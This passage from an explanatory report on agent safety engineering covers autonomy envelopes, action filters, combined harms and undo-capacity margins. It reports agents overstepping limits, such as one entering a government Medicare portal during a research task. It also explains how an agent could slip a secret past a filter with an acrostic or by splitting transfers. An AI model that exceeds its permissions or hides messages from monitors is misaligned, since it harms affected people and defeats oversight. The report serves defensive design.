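Someone designing an agent to research medical spending would anticipate failures such as wrong figures and invented sources, but before 2026 few designers would have listed breaking into a government server. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so designers can't list them all in advance and tests alone can't establish safety.

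In a benchmark of 16 popular agents, none scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). The benchmark predates the newest models, so its scores are out of date, but the gap still suggests that teaching a model to avoid harmful text doesn't automatically teach it to avoid harmful actions.

Side-effect measures were meant to cover unlisted harms with one general penalty, but they miss harms that leave the agent's options open. It is more practical to list what the agent may do, and under what conditions, and block everything else. For example, a designer who permits only database reads doesn't have to anticipate every way an agent could destroy a database.

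Bensalem and colleagues develop this into an operating domain for agents. Besides physical surroundings, sensors and circumstances such as the time of day, it includes who has authority over the agent and what social rules apply, such as privacy. Inside the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the envelope may only shrink. For a coding agent like Replit's, an envelope with invented numbers might look like this:

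| Conditions | Permitted tools | Steps before a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy of the database | All | 500 |
| Production database | Reading only | 50 |
| Code freeze | Planning only | 20 |
| Not clear which database is connected | None | Hand over to a person at once |

The last row matters most, because an agent that mistakes production for a test copy is allowed the widest range of actions where they can do the most harm. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise ice has the same problem.

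A list of permitted tools also depends on each tool doing what its description says. Bellay and colleagues mention the extreme case of a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. The hotel's query for old bookings is a more ordinary case, since a designer could reasonably permit it without knowing about the date format.

Narrow domains therefore make surprises less common but do not eliminate them. With narrow domains, designers also specify many small safe regions for particular jobs instead of one for a general agent, so an agent that meets a new kind of job has to wait for someone to specify a safe region for it.

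### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Bellay and colleagues describe "mosaic" actions, in which steps that each seem harmless combine into something forbidden. In one of their examples, an armed autonomous vehicle must not target civilians but treats "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. A filter that checks each action separately may allow both.

An agent can reveal private information without being attacked. Suppose a personnel agent reports that the average salary in a team of five is $60,000. One person leaves, and the agent reports that the average for the other four is $58,000. The totals are $300,000 and $232,000, so anyone who saw both reports can work out that the person who left earned $68,000. Each report on its own would pass a rule against revealing an individual's pay.

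The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. For money, the history is a single running total, which Wu and colleagues use to catch a large transfer that an agent has split into several small ones. Shields also keep history in the state to enforce rules about the order of events. For the salary reports, a filter could refuse to give the average for any group that differs by one person from a group already reported.

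These remedies work only for combinations that somebody has recognised as harmful. There are too many combinations to check them all, since 100 past actions form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets. A history kept for one agent also misses steps that another agent takes. Bellay and colleagues suggest adding an "envisioning" step, in which the agent considers the consequences of all its proposed actions together and what would happen if one failed. They also suggest a second agent that looks for dangerous combinations. Both might catch cases that no rule covers, but neither provides a guarantee, because a language model would make the judgement.

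There is also a theoretical limit, which Bellay and colleagues summarise from earlier work. Strict "censurability", the requirement that a model never produce a forbidden output, is impossible except in trivial cases, because a mapping between strings can disguise a forbidden message as a permitted one. Suppose an agent must not reveal the password "tulip". It can write "The umbrella leaks in places", and a reader who knows to take the first letters gets the password. It could also send the sentence one word a day over five days.

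This result limits filters that judge the meaning of messages, but many effects don't depend on meaning. A transfer of $500 lowers the balance by $500 however the agent describes it. An agent also can't encode a secret it has never read. If the agent has to read a secret, a filter can block its contact with outsiders afterwards, as Wu and colleagues' filter does, but this prevents any task that requires reading a secret and then contacting outsiders.

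### People and programs that respond

In Wu and colleagues' formal model, only the agent acts, and its action and the present state completely determine the next state. This is accurate for a ledger that only one agent can write to, but it leaves out what people and automated systems do after they receive an email.

An agent that assumed the worst about everyone could treat almost no action as safe, because any recipient might misuse any message. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this problem for cars by relying on agreed limits to what other drivers may do.

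Online services could agree on similar limits. If hotels promised to hold every cancelled room for ten minutes before reselling it, an agent that cancelled the wrong booking would have that long to correct the mistake. A filter could use this time in its calculations, much as a car uses the braking limit of the car in front. Banks could promise to hold unusual payments for an hour, or software hosts could promise to keep backups for 30 days after a deletion.

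Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email warning about the Medicare incident, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident only nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A recovery plan therefore can't safely depend on a government agency reading a security warning within a few hours, even though that assumption looks reasonable. The portal also accepted the agent's instructions, so a filter can't rely on a server to refuse whatever its owner wants to forbid.

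Agreements of this kind are easiest when few parties are involved and each has a reason to cooperate. They offer little protection against attackers, who have no reason to keep them, whereas most drivers share an interest in not crashing.

### Stopping that does damage

Most filters for software agents end by refusing the action and stopping the agent. That would have been safe in both incidents, because the database would have stayed as it was and the research would have been late, but stopping can also cause harm. If an agent charges a hotel guest's card and stops before recording the booking, the guest has paid for a room that isn't reserved. If an agent that watches for server failures overnight stops, nobody answers the next alarm.

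Designers can often arrange a short task so that every intermediate state is acceptable. To move 10,000 records between two systems, an agent can copy them all, check the copies and only then delete the originals. If it stops halfway, some records are duplicated but none are lost. Moving the records one at a time is just as fast, but an interruption can leave them split between the two systems. If a single database holds everything, a transaction gives the same protection automatically.

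A continuous task needs something that can take over from the agent. Bensalem and colleagues' operational layer can restrict the agent's plan, hand control to a person, or move the system to a "minimal risk condition", a planned state of low risk. For the server alarms, a simple program that telephones an engineer could take over.

The fallback has to work from any state the agent might be in. Handing over to a person doesn't help if the person is asleep or needs half an hour to understand what the agent was doing. Staging also can't help once an irreversible step is under way, so designers should put that step last, after all the checks.

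### A margin measured in undo capacity

For reversible actions, we can do a calculation much like the one for a car and a wall. The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

A company's database keeps a log from which it can undo the last 10,000 changes. An agent has made 6,000 changes since someone last checked the data. It makes at most 50 changes a second, and if it starts making errors, someone notices and stops it within 60 seconds. The company wants to be able to return to the data it last checked. If *C* is the capacity of the log, *O* the number of outstanding changes, *r* the agent's highest rate and *T* the time to notice an error, the margin is

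*C* − *O* − *rT* = 10,000 − 6,000 − 50 × 60 = 1,000 changes

If an error happens now, the agent can make 3,000 more changes before anyone stops it. That would bring the total to 9,000, which is 1,000 fewer than the log can undo. The 3,000 changes correspond to the distance a car travels while its driver reacts. Nothing here corresponds to braking distance, because the program can stop the agent between one change and the next.

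| Variation on the example | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 changes |
| Agent makes at most 20 changes a second | 2,800 changes |
| People take 90 seconds to notice an error | −500 changes |
| 8,000 changes are outstanding | −1,000 changes |

At full speed, the agent uses up its margin in 20 seconds. A filter could then pause it until someone checks the data, or slow it down. The highest safe rate is (*C* − *O*)/*T*, which is about 67 changes a second in the example and falls to 33 when 8,000 changes are outstanding. An agent that always worked at this rate would slow down steadily and never fill the log, just as a car controlled by a barrier-function filter slows as it nears a wall and never hits it.

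Checking the data is the bottleneck. The agent makes 6,000 changes in two minutes, but a person who spent five seconds on each would need more than eight hours to check them. The company can test a sample or use automatic checks, but then its estimate of *T* depends on how many errors those checks catch.

The margin also depends heavily on how quickly errors are detected. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to document the Medicare breach. If detecting errors took that long, an agent making 50 changes a second would make about 233 million changes before detection. To stay within the remaining 4,000 places in the log, it could make at most 74 changes a day.

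Nobody can undo a sent email, so its undo capacity is zero and it has no margin by this measure. An outbox that held each message for longer than *T* would let the company cancel the mistaken ones.

The calculation ignores leaked data. If an agent copies customers' addresses to a public page, undoing the change removes the page but not the copies that strangers have made. The calculation also counts all changes equally, although one wrong digit in a payroll file can do more damage than 1,000 misspelt street names. The company could weight each kind of change, so that altering a salary used up 500 places in the log and correcting a spelling used up one, but someone would have to choose the weights.

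Several assumptions could also fail. The limit of 50 a second must apply to changes, not commands, because one command can alter every record in a table. The agent must not be able to delete the log. Other people may have built on the outstanding changes, so undoing them could destroy good work. The company doesn't know whether its capacity is actually 10,000 until it has practised a full restoration.

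### Which digital tasks have a margin

A designer can compute a margin when some quantity measures the harm, each action changes that quantity by a limited amount, and the system can enforce the limit. Many tasks lack such a quantity but still have a clear rule that a program can check. In other tasks, whether an action is harmful depends on meaning or on other people's reactions, and no rule can determine this in advance.

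| What a designer can specify | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A margin | Spending from a prepaid account; editing records with a tested undo log and a rate limit; using rented computing time up to a quota | The system counts the quantity and can stop the agent before it runs out |
| Only a boundary | Emailing approved recipients; reading files in one folder; keeping out of a production database during a freeze | A program can tell permitted from forbidden, but not how close an action is to harm |
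| Neither | Negotiating with a supplier; deciding which facts to reveal to a journalist; open-ended research on strangers' websites | Harm depends on interpretation, on what others already know or on how they respond |

A task's category depends as much on the system as on the task itself, so designers can move a task up the table. Deleting records with an unrestricted command has only a boundary, because the agent either has permission or doesn't. A tool that deletes 50 records at a time and keeps copies adds a margin. Research on the open web belongs in the last row, but an agent that can only fill in the Medicare portal's report form has a boundary.

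Moving a task up usually makes the agent slower or less flexible. A company may accept that for payroll but not for research, where the agent is useful because it can follow unexpected leads.

One job can also fall into all three rows. Suppose a hotel uses an agent to answer complaints. The hotel can give it $500 a day for refunds, and the amount left is a margin. It can let the agent write only to the guest who complained, which is a boundary. But an apology that admits fault might calm the guest or lead to a lawsuit, and the hotel can't determine which from rules about amounts or recipients. For that part of the job, it has to trust the model's judgement or have someone read the draft.
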